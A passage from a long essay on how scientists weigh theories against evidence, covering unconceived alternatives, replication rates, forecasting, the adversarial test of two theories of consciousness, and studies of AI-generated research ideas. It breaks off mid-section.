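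The study also does not show that accommodation is as good as prediction. General relativity had no adjustable quantity that Einstein could set to match Mercury's motion, but a letter he wrote in 1915 strongly suggests that the known motion helped him choose among possible equations. If it did, Mercury's motion is weaker evidence for the theory, but still evidence. For example, if he had chosen among five equally probable sets of equations, only one of which fitted Mercury, the Bayes factor of 29 that Jefferys and Berger calculated would fall to about 6.

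One advantage of old data is that the people who collected them could not have been trying to confirm the theory. Several people who knew that the planet Vulcan had been predicted reported seeing it, though it does not exist, and some critics have accused Eddington of wanting to prove Einstein right. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) argues that accommodated data, which were known before the theory was built to explain them, can therefore be more trustworthy than predicted data.

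### Testing a theory on old data

None of these arguments depends on when the data were collected, so someone who has only old data can still get most of the benefits of prediction, for example by holding some of the data back while building the theory. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, explains why a model's fit to the data used to build it can't be judged in the same way as its fit to held-back data. The usual statistical guarantees apply only if the researcher chose the model without using the test cases. If a model chosen this way is wrong 20% of the time, its error rate on 100 held-back cases will usually be within about 4 percentage points of 20%.

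Held-back data lose their value if researchers keep testing theories on them. Mayo discusses a study that compared many details of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of showing a link that doesn't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Trying 20 theories on the same held-back data and reporting the best one creates the same problem.

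Researchers often know the old results too well to set them aside as a test. Anyone building a theory of economic growth, for example, already knows roughly how the twentieth century went. Researchers can still write down the theory's assumptions and set every adjustable quantity from other data before they work out what the theory implies. Other people can then check whether the known result follows from the theory or had to be put in. Supporters of rival theories of consciousness now do something similar for new experiments, in what they call adversarial collaborations. According to *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, the aim is to test each theory on evidence that it can predict, not merely accommodate.

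Researchers should also count the rival theories that fit a result equally well. Brush (2010) points out in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* that even a successful prediction does not show whether another hypothesis would have led to the same prediction. If ten incompatible theories are equally probable before a result and give that result the same probability, none can have more than a one in ten chance of being true afterwards.

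## What if the right theory has not been thought of yet?

People can compare a theory only with rivals that somebody has proposed. In 1900, comparing the published explanations of Mercury's extra motion could not have led anyone to the right one, because nobody had proposed it yet. Much scientific reasoning consists of comparisons like this, and philosophers disagree about how often the right theory is missing from them.

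### The best of a bad lot

Inference to the best explanation means comparing the available explanations of some facts and inferring that the best one is true. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the name popular in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) introduces the idea with an example in which two friends fall out after a terrible row and somebody later sees them jogging together. The best explanation that comes to mind is that they have made up, so most people would conclude that they have. Scientists also reason this way. J. J. Thomson found that cathode rays carried negative charge, and that electric and magnetic forces bent them as they would bend charged particles. He wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays were charged particles, which physicists now call electrons.

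Thomson was right, but a scientist may see no escape from a conclusion only because nobody has thought of the alternative. Bas van Fraassen raised this objection to the whole method in 1989. Scientists can rank only the theories they have, he wrote in a passage quoted by Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, so their choice "may well be the best of a bad lot". The probability of the winning theory has two factors:

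P(winner is true) = P(truth is on the list) × P(winner is true, if the truth is on the list)

Suppose that, after considering all the evidence, a scientist gives a 30% chance that the true theory is among those proposed so far. Suppose also that the leading theory is 29 times as probable as all its proposed rivals together. Its probability is then 0.30 × 29/30, or 29%. Eliminating all those rivals would raise it only to 30%, if the chance that the true theory has been proposed stayed the same.

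Adding "none of the above" to the list of theories guarantees that the list covers the truth, but nobody can say what "none of the above" predicts. Suppose theories A and B each start with a 15% chance of being true, which leaves 70% for theories nobody has thought of. An experiment then gives a result that had a 50% chance if A is true and a 0.5% chance if B is true, making A 100 times as probable as B. If the result also had a 50% chance under the unknown theories, A's probability rises only to 18%. If it had a 0.5% chance under them, A's probability rises to 95%. Evidence can therefore make it probable that one of the named theories is true, but only if scientists have reason to think the same evidence would be unlikely under the unknown theories.

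Peter Lipton, who defended inference to the best explanation, thought van Fraassen's position was unstable. Van Fraassen allowed, at least for the sake of argument, that scientists rank theories reliably. Lipton replied that they could do this only with many true background theories, which they must have thought of earlier, so they must also be good at thinking of true theories. Dellsén answers that scientists can rank theories competently by the standards of false background theories. Geologists did this when they rejected Wegener's theory of moving continents because the accepted physics of the Earth seemed to rule it out.

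### Successful theories that scientists abandoned

History gives some idea of how often the true theory has been missing from those scientists had considered. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Laudan attacked the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. He listed successful theories that scientists later abandoned as false. The list, which Psillos reproduces, includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of early medicine, phlogiston, and caloric, a fluid that chemists once identified with heat.

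Laudan's best example is the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Aether theories explained reflection, refraction and polarisation, and Fresnel's version predicted the bright spot in the shadow of a disc. According to Laudan, they did far better at the time than the atomic theory, which was right. James Clerk Maxwell thought the aether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Such cases are the basis for the pessimistic induction, the argument that successful past theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too.

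According to Votsis's review, Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His argument is based on these failures rather than on the failure of past theories. Brigandt's review (2007) quotes his claim that the record supports a "new induction over the history of science", which would apply to current theories as well.

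In the nineteenth century, for example, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a different mechanism for heredity. All three were wrong, so even someone choosing among them with perfect judgement would have picked a false theory. Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton did not propose that chromosomes carry the hereditary material until the early twentieth century.

Stanford's argument threatens any theory that scientists accept because they have eliminated its rivals. Konstantinou (2022), in a handout on the problem, traces the worry to Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

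One reply is that the lists are selective. Laudan collected failures, and a dozen failures would be alarming among fifteen successful theories but not among a thousand. His list therefore can't show how probable it is that a successful theory is false, though the aether alone would be enough to show that a false theory can succeed.

Another reply is that many of the failed theories come from young sciences, which had few demanding tests. This is fair for humours and crystalline spheres, but not for the aether, which belonged to a physics with precise measurements and advanced mathematics. According to Stanford (2003), defenders of the pessimistic induction argue that the successes of past and present theories differ at most in degree.

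The best reply is that much of an old theory often survives in its successor. Henri Poincaré made this point in 1900, when French intellectuals were declaring science bankrupt because its theories kept collapsing. Fresnel had worked out how much light a surface reflects by treating light as a motion of the aether. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism kept the same equations but interpreted them completely differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains that, for Poincaré, the lasting knowledge in science is of the relations between things, which equations express. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann thought that more than equations could last, and the survival of atoms in later theories has proved him right.

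Modern philosophers have developed this reply by identifying the parts of a false theory that produced its success and arguing that those parts were roughly true. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) calls this one of the most prominent strategies but presents new historical cases against it. Stanford calls such replies Pyrrhic victories. The lasting parts of a theory are easier to pick out once its successor is known. Maxwell, whose work helped to preserve Fresnel's equations, considered the aether exceptionally secure, but later physicists dropped it.

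Chakravartty (2016) argues that a good answer to the pessimistic induction would also answer Stanford. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, disagrees because he thinks unconceived alternatives help to explain why science falls short. The survival of old equations supports relying on a theory where people have tested it, but gives much less support to its mechanism or to its predictions about conditions nobody has observed.

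### Davey's reply

Scientists could respond by claiming less. Theo Kuipers, for example, would infer only that the best available theory is closer to the truth than its available rivals. Dellsén thinks this weaker claim often isn't enough. Policies to limit global warming rest on the belief that human activity almost certainly causes much of it, not merely that this theory is better than the available alternatives.

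Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, keeps the stronger conclusion but requires more evidence for it. He imagines waking to a filthy kitchen while angry with one of his two flatmates. He immediately blames that flatmate and is too angry to think of the other. His explanation is the best he has because he has considered no others. Davey calls this an easy bad lot, since a little care would have prevented it. He therefore requires a justified belief that the theory is the best of all the easily available explanations, including any that someone could find by calming down, checking a textbook or asking a knowledgeable friend.

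But care isn't always enough. Suppose explorers look for Bigfoot in a forest whose wildlife nobody knows well. They search by day and by night, in winter and in summer, and leave hidden cameras, but they don't find it. The best available explanation is that Bigfoot isn't there. But they keep finding strange and unexpected plants and animals, and the forest might be much larger than they think, or contain animals that are extraordinarily good at avoiding people. This is what Davey calls a hard bad lot, where the explorers know too little to tell whether their explanation will still be the best one after they explore further.

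His final rule allows people to infer that a theory is true only if they are justified in believing two things:

1. The theory is the best of all the easily available explanations.
2. It would remain the best if scientific inquiry freely continued, whatever new evidence and explanations turned up.

The word "freely" matters because a dictator could keep a theory dominant by banning research, and that dominance would give nobody a reason to believe the theory.

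The second condition covers even theories that nobody has thought of, and Davey uses Mayo's severe tests to explain how it can be met. The physicist Jean Perrin wanted to know whether Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, had a cause outside the liquid. Any outside cause would have made the particles move in a coordinated pattern, and his experiments would almost certainly have detected it. He found only uncoordinated motion, which counted against every outside cause, including those that nobody had imagined.

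Davey also cites Newton's law of gravity, which the discovery of Neptune supported so well that a better rival seemed extremely unlikely. He says the Newtonian explanation of the planets' orbits is still correct, because general relativity gives nearly the same results. But Le Verrier had the same grounds for trusting the law in 1859, and he was wrong about Mercury as a result. Davey accepts that a justified belief can turn out to be wrong, so this case doesn't refute his rule, but it shows how hard it is to know when the second condition holds.

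He leaves another objection open. Evidence that a theory will stay ahead of all future rivals might be enough to establish the theory directly, without inference to the best explanation. Perrin's experiment seems to be an example. Even so, the rule is a useful warning to people in new fields, where the second condition is hardest to meet.

### When nobody can find an alternative

For some theories, nobody can carry out a severe test. According to string theory, the fundamental particles are tiny vibrating strings, but physicists expect its characteristic effects at energies many orders of magnitude beyond what experiments can reach. Some physicists trust it partly because a long search has turned up no satisfactory alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved that failing to find an alternative can be evidence for a theory.

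Their theorem concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. This is a weaker claim than that it is true. They treat theories that make the same predictions as one theory, and they don't count a small change to a parameter as a new theory, since otherwise anybody could produce alternatives without end. The failed search affects the theory's probability only through the number of alternatives that exist, which nobody knows. The proof rests on five assumptions:

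1. For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search would say nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and a more difficult problem never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists have already found an adequate theory.
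5. Scientists are unsure of the number of alternatives, and at least two of the numbers they consider possible make a real difference. At some level of difficulty, the smaller number makes a failed search more likely, and it also makes the theory more likely to be adequate.

The failed search for alternatives therefore raises the probability that the theory is adequate. This is true even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain there are.

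The theorem doesn't establish the size of the increase, which may be small. Suppose a theory has either one alternative or nine, with equal probability, and exactly one of the candidates is adequate. If scientists were equally likely to have found any of the candidates first, their theory has a 50% chance of being adequate in the first case and 10% in the second, or 30% overall. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is hard, a search for alternatives fails 95% of the time, however many there are. If it is easy, the search fails 50% of the time with one alternative and 5% of the time with nine.

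When the search fails, the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 30% to 34%, and the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 78%. If scientists had known that the problem was easy, the same failure would have raised the theory's probability to 46%.

Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may show mainly that a problem is too complicated for current science. In 1823 the chemists Jean-Louis Prevost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas failed to isolate the colouring matter of blood, and said this gave them "almost the certainty that one will never be able to find it". Other scientists isolated the substance, now called haemoglobin, within about forty years.

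Van Basshuysen (2015) says in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* that the proof of the no alternatives argument begs the question against empiricists, because it can't persuade anyone who doubts that a theory can gain support without evidence from its own subject. In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) examines the second assumption, that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent, and proves a more general theorem. Menon (2019) objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the increase is significant only with implausibly tuned prior probabilities. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful field of research.

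That reply makes the field's record important. Dawid and colleagues suggest that if similar theories in a research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the same may be true of the next theory. From the 1980s, particle physicists argued that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, and in 2012 experiments at CERN found a Higgs boson. But many theorists also expected the same collider to find supersymmetric particles, and it hasn't. The Higgs mechanism also belonged to a theory that experiments had already tested extensively, so its success is weak evidence about string theory. Davey regards string theory as a hard bad lot. He says it may be the best available explanation, but that alone doesn't justify believing its extraordinary claims about the dimensions of space. The failed search for alternatives is a better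 reason to keep working on string theory than to believe it.

### Forty-six years of failed explanations

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity, in which a metal cooled below a certain temperature loses all its electrical resistance. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it in 1957. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (Schmalian, 2010) describes the attempts in between, by Einstein, Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg, Lev Landau, Richard Feynman and others.

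In 1922 Einstein suggested that the current in a superconductor ran along closed chains of molecules, which continually exchanged electrons with their neighbours. He proposed testing this by joining two different metals, since the chains would break where the metals met and no supercurrent should pass between them. Kamerlingh Onnes tried it with lead and tin, and the current passed. Einstein's paper came out with a postscript reporting the result. More care could not have led Einstein to the right theory, because it needed quantum mechanics, which Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger formulated only in 1925 and 1926. Einstein wrote that physicists were "very far from being able to compose a theory" out of such vague ideas.

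With quantum mechanics, physicists soon explained magnets and ordinary conductors, but superconductors still defeated them. Landau and Felix Bloch independently borrowed an idea from magnetism. An iron magnet can stay magnetised without any outside help, so perhaps a superconductor naturally carries a current in its most stable state. In 1933 Landau wrote the free energy F, which is lowest in that state, in terms of the current j:

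F(j) = F(0) + ½aj² + ¼bj⁴

Here b is positive, and a is positive above the temperature at which superconductivity begins and negative below it. Above that temperature, F is lowest when there is no current. Below it, F is lowest when j² = −a/b, so a current flows by itself. The theory correctly gave a sudden jump in the metal's heat capacity, but Landau warned that the current seemed to vary with temperature in the wrong way.

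Bloch then proved that the idea could not work. Suppose N electrons, each of mass m, have a total momentum P in their lowest-energy state. Now give each electron a small extra momentum δ in the opposite direction. The forces depend only on where the particles are, so only the energy of motion changes:

change in energy = −δP/m + Nδ²/2m

For any δ between 0 and 2P/N, this change is negative, so the state with a current wasn't the one with the lowest energy. Physicists also joked about Bloch's second theorem, that every theory of superconductivity can be disproved. Landau's theory didn't last, but in 1950 he and Vitaly Ginzburg used a similar expansion to describe superconductors correctly, still without explaining what caused the effect.

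Many physicists had also been trying to explain the wrong thing. They thought of a superconductor as a perfect conductor, which would trap any magnetic field inside it when it was cooled. In 1933 Walter Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld showed that a superconductor pushes the field out. Yet after the Second World War Heisenberg still treated perfect conduction as the basic fact. He thought superconductivity arose because the electrical repulsion between electrons made some of them settle in fixed places. If repulsion was the cause, he wrote, "one can scarcely think of any other mechanism" that would make the energies involved so small. In 1948 Fritz London showed that Heisenberg's mechanism could not produce superconductivity.

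Heisenberg had considered only explanations based on electrical repulsion, and the right one was not among them. In 1950 two American groups found that the temperature at which a metal becomes superconducting depends on the mass of its atoms. Herbert Fröhlich had predicted this, and he and Bardeen independently concluded that vibrations of the metal's atoms draw electrons together.

Even then, nobody could show that this attraction led to superconductivity. In 1956 Feynman said that Fröhlich and Bardeen had the right model and that somebody only had to solve it. He had calculated the effect of the vibrations very accurately, as a series of small corrections to the behaviour of ordinary electrons, but never obtained a superconductor. He concluded, correctly, that no calculation of that kind would work. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer succeeded the following year by treating the electrons as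 bound in pairs. The right mechanism had been a candidate since 1950, but for seven years nobody could show that it explained the facts.

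## How often do plausible theories survive a test, and can experts tell which will?

People remember the failed theories of superconductivity because famous physicists proposed them, so these cases can't show how often plausible theories fail. Estimating that requires a field where researchers test many plausible ideas in a similar way and record the failures. Medicine, genetics and psychology come closest.

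### Drug candidates

A new drug usually relies on a theory about a disease, for example that blocking a certain protein will slow it. Laboratory work has normally supported that theory before a company gives the drug to people, but only about 10% of the programmes that reach human trials end in an approved drug, according to *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024).

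Some of the failed drugs may have had a sound theory behind them. An unsafe drug may still act on the right protein, and an ineffective one may have acted on it too weakly. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026) attributes about half of failures to drugs that don't work well enough and a quarter to drugs that aren't safe, or about 45 and 22 out of every 100 candidates.

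Genetic evidence helps to predict which drug programmes will succeed. Some people are born with a variant of a gene that changes how much of a protein they make or how well it works. If they get a disease unusually often or rarely, the protein probably helps to cause it. Minikel and colleagues took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a database of drug programmes, and compared them with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. In 7.3% of the pairs, geneticists had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market as those without it. If 10% of all programmes succeed, about 23% succeed with genetic support and 9% without it. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026) puts the advantage at 2.76 times, using more genetic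 data.

The advantage was greatest, at 3.7 times, when the evidence came from a catalogue of inherited disorders, probably because the gene responsible is clearer in those cases. How strongly the gene affected the disease made little difference.

Geneticists found most of these links after the drug programmes had begun, so the figure of 2.6 mostly describes a pattern in past results. A drug's success might have led them to study its target, which would exaggerate the advantage. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved*, therefore checked whether genetic evidence also predicted later approvals, and found that it did for disorders caused by a single gene.

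### Candidate genes for depression

Psychiatric geneticists used to choose genes to study by thinking about mechanisms. Many antidepressants act on a protein that transports serotonin, for example, so the gene for that protein was an obvious candidate. By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, but few groups' results agreed. One analysis pooled 39 studies of the serotonin transporter gene, covering 6,836 patients, and found that one version of the gene raised the odds of depression by 9%. The studies averaged about 175 patients each, far too few to detect such a small effect.

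In 2019 Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most popular candidate genes for depression in much larger samples. They found little evidence that any of them affected risk, as *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* reports. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) describes related findings, in which a candidate gene changes how exercise affects depression, as often biologically plausible but statistically unlikely.

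The researchers were right that genes affect depression. Genome-wide studies, which test variants across all the chromosomes whether or not they have a believable mechanism, have since linked depression to many places in the genome, each with a very small effect. Studies of this kind also supplied much of the evidence that helped predict which drugs would succeed. In this field, searching without regard to mechanism worked better than starting from one.

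### Registered reports and replications

In most of psychology, researchers and journals can decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, and they tend to prefer positive ones. With a registered report, the journal instead reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data, and if it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* says that over 300 journals now offer it.

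In 2021 Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of registered reports in psychology and 96% of ordinary psychology papers, according to *Preregistration in practice*. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, so 44% may be too low for psychology as a whole. But 96% is too high to be believable, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would produce positive results only 80% of the time.

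Another way to test published findings is to repeat the studies with new data. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, did this for 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the original. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

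This work was part of SCORE, a project of 865 researchers funded by DARPA, an American military research agency. Another SCORE team gave the original data from each of 100 papers to at least five analysts, who chose their own methods. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of the new analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found an effect of nearly the same size.

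A successful replication supports the finding more than the theory behind it. Astronomers confirmed Mercury's extra motion many times, but each confirmation supported general relativity and the hypothetical planet Vulcan equally.

### Why the rates can't be combined

| Field | What researchers tested | Share that succeeded | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Drug programmes in human trials | About 10% | Approval |
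| Psychiatric genetics | 18 popular candidate genes for depression | Little evidence for any | A link with depression |
| Psychology | Hypotheses in registered reports | 44% | A positive result |
| Social and behavioural sciences | Published positive claims from 164 papers | 49% | A significant result with the same pattern |

Averaging these figures into a general survival rate for plausible theories would be a mistake, partly because the fields choose their hypotheses differently. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true. Each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. They will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 64% of their positive results are right. If 500 of the hypotheses were true, 94% would be right. If only one were true, which is more like picking a gene out of the whole genome,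 fewer than 2% would be right.

The size of the effects matters too. If the effects in the first example were so small that each study had a 20% chance of detecting a real one, 31% of the positive results would be right. A field can therefore have a low success rate because it tests bold ideas or looks for small effects, even if its researchers are good at coming up with theories.

The success rate can depend as much on how success is defined as on the field. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to their replications and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original study's data as evidence for its own result. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error, and most of the original effects were too large for that.

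### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Researchers could save a lot of money if experts could tell in advance which ideas would survive a test. Prediction markets are one way to measure whether they can. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular study replicates. If a contract pays 100 points and trades at 70, the traders together give the study a 70% chance of replicating.

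Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on well-known experiments in social psychology and decision-making. Each trader received $50 to bet with, the original papers and the replication plans. The prices implied that 70% of the experiments would replicate, but only 57% did. The traders had some idea which ones would replicate, with a correlation between price and outcome of 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). When the same people gave their own estimates in a survey, the correlation was only 0.26 and the interval included zero, so they may have been guessing. Earlier markets were somewhat better at picking out the studies that replicated, with a correlation of 0.58, but overestimated the replication rate by a similar amount.

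SCORE collected forecasts on a much larger scale. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026), two groups of forecasters assessed 3,000 papers. One group used surveys and markets, and the other discussed each paper in a structured way before giving estimates. Only 37 high-powered replications were available to check the forecasts against. The markets typically classified 73% of these correctly and the discussion groups 68%. Both rates are better than chance, and the difference between them is about two papers.

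Experience may not help much in predicting which claims will replicate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), Marcoci and colleagues found that beginners and experienced forecasters both beat chance, with no significant difference between them. Computers have done worse so far. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026) reports that three AI systems built for SCORE could not tell which claims would replicate. Newer systems show some improvement in the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition that began in 2025. It scores forecasts by their squared error, so always answering 50% gets 0.25. No system beat that score in the first round, but nearly all did in the second.

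A forecast with 73% accuracy is useful, but it is much weaker evidence than a replication. If forecasters are right 73% of the time whether or not a study will replicate, a favourable forecast multiplies the odds of replication by 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. A large replication is almost certain to detect an effect of the original size, but if there is no effect, it has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the same direction. A successful replication can therefore multiply the odds that the effect is real by about 40.

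Forecasts are probably most useful for deciding which studies to test. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a market to choose which experiments they would replicate.

These forecasters also had an easier task than someone judging a new theory. They could see how large the original study was and how strong its result was, and they only had to predict whether nearly the same experiment would produce the same result. Their record is therefore weak evidence that experts can tell which theory will survive a new kind of test.

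### Two theories of consciousness

Replications test one finding at a time, but scientists can also test competing theories against each other. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, according to *The New York Times* (2025), and their supporters have usually run experiments designed to favor their own theory. In 2018 a group of neuroscientists began planning an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of two leading theories would agree on a test and neutral researchers would carry it out.

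Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network of brain regions, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front, broadcasts it across the brain. Integrated information theory starts from features of experience, such as its unity and rich detail, and concludes that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. Its supporters expect to find the most important network towards the back of the brain.

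The two sides agreed on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which describes the plan, was published in February 2023, four months before the team presented its results. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the full results of tests on 256 people. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 120 of them with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.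 For the first two groups, the team developed its analysis methods on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Mainly at the back | At the front as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
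| What happens while the image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, but the front responded only when the image appeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the back, briefly | Neither pattern, on the agreed measure |

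The missing response at the front was the most serious problem for global workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern, although ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect it. Integrated information theory's main failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back, but this is weaker evidence because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the team needed to look, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. A different measure of synchrony did match global workspace theory, but the two sides had not agreed on it beforehand.

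The results encouraged supporters of both theories. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* argues that several analyses confirmed key predictions of global workspace theory, including the brief response when an image appears. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results backed their view that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness.

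Other scientists objected to the contest. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and doubted that it meaningfully tested either theory. In September 2023 he and others published an open letter, eventually signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, which seem to imply that even plants might be slightly conscious. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that the theory accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms, and that the attack revealed a crisis in the dominant approach to studying it.

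The label "pseudoscience" seems unfair to a theory whose supporters had just agreed to a test that it partly failed. But the critics were right that the test could reveal little about the theory's central claims. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, and that supporters could change those predictions while keeping the core, much as Lakatos described. Suppose the front of the brain had a 60% chance of responding when the image disappeared if the core of global workspace theory is right, and a 50% chance if it is wrong. The missing response then multiplies the odds of the core being right by 0.4/0.5, lowering them by only a fifth.

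The two theories also shared their predictions with others. Some give the prefrontal cortex a similar role, so the missing information there counts against them too, and several others expect consciousness to depend on the back of the brain. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that the contest revealed more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories.

Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from* called the result "effectively a draw". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told the magazine that the contest probably wouldn't change the minds of either theory's supporters but might shift views in the wider field. Lau saw no sign that it had affected the theories. The contest's clearest benefit so far is a list of specific failures that each side now has to explain. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues have since set out plans to test the same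 two theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

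## Can AI systems produce good theories, or mainly plausible ones?

A language model can write a research proposal in minutes, so plausible ideas are even easier to produce now than when theorists rushed to explain the 750 GeV bump. Somebody still has to test an idea to find out whether it is good. So far AI systems have done best on problems where a computer can check each attempt quickly, and less well where a test takes people weeks or months.

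### Ideas before and after testing

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether research ideas that look good on paper still look good after someone carries them out. Experts wrote some of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, wrote the rest. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, for example to make their answers less biased or more accurate. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored the written ideas and preferred the AI system's.

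Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them a human or an AI idea on a topic they had chosen. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote up their results as a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of 10:

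| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but the evidence for that difference is weaker. If each project's four or five reviews are treated as independent, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, and when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

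Changes made along the way explain little of the drop. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, all to details such as the choice of dataset. For six of the AI ideas, they replaced a costly human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

A better explanation is that the reviewers had more information the second time. When they read only the proposals, they often assumed that the method would work. After testing, they could see whether it had worked, whether it beat strong alternatives and how much computing it needed. Early scores predicted later ones poorly, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting as proposals tended to seem less exciting than the others after testing.

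### Theories checked against later papers

A prompting method is much narrower than a theory. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, used a language model to generate 2,856 theories about AI and language processing. Each typically contained one or two laws, the conditions under which they should hold, and the evidence for them. A law might be that a certain kind of memory helps a language model answer questions. For some theories the model relied only on its training, and for others it also had results from up to 100 papers. Within each group, Jansen and colleagues asked for accurate theories in half the runs and novel ones in the other half.

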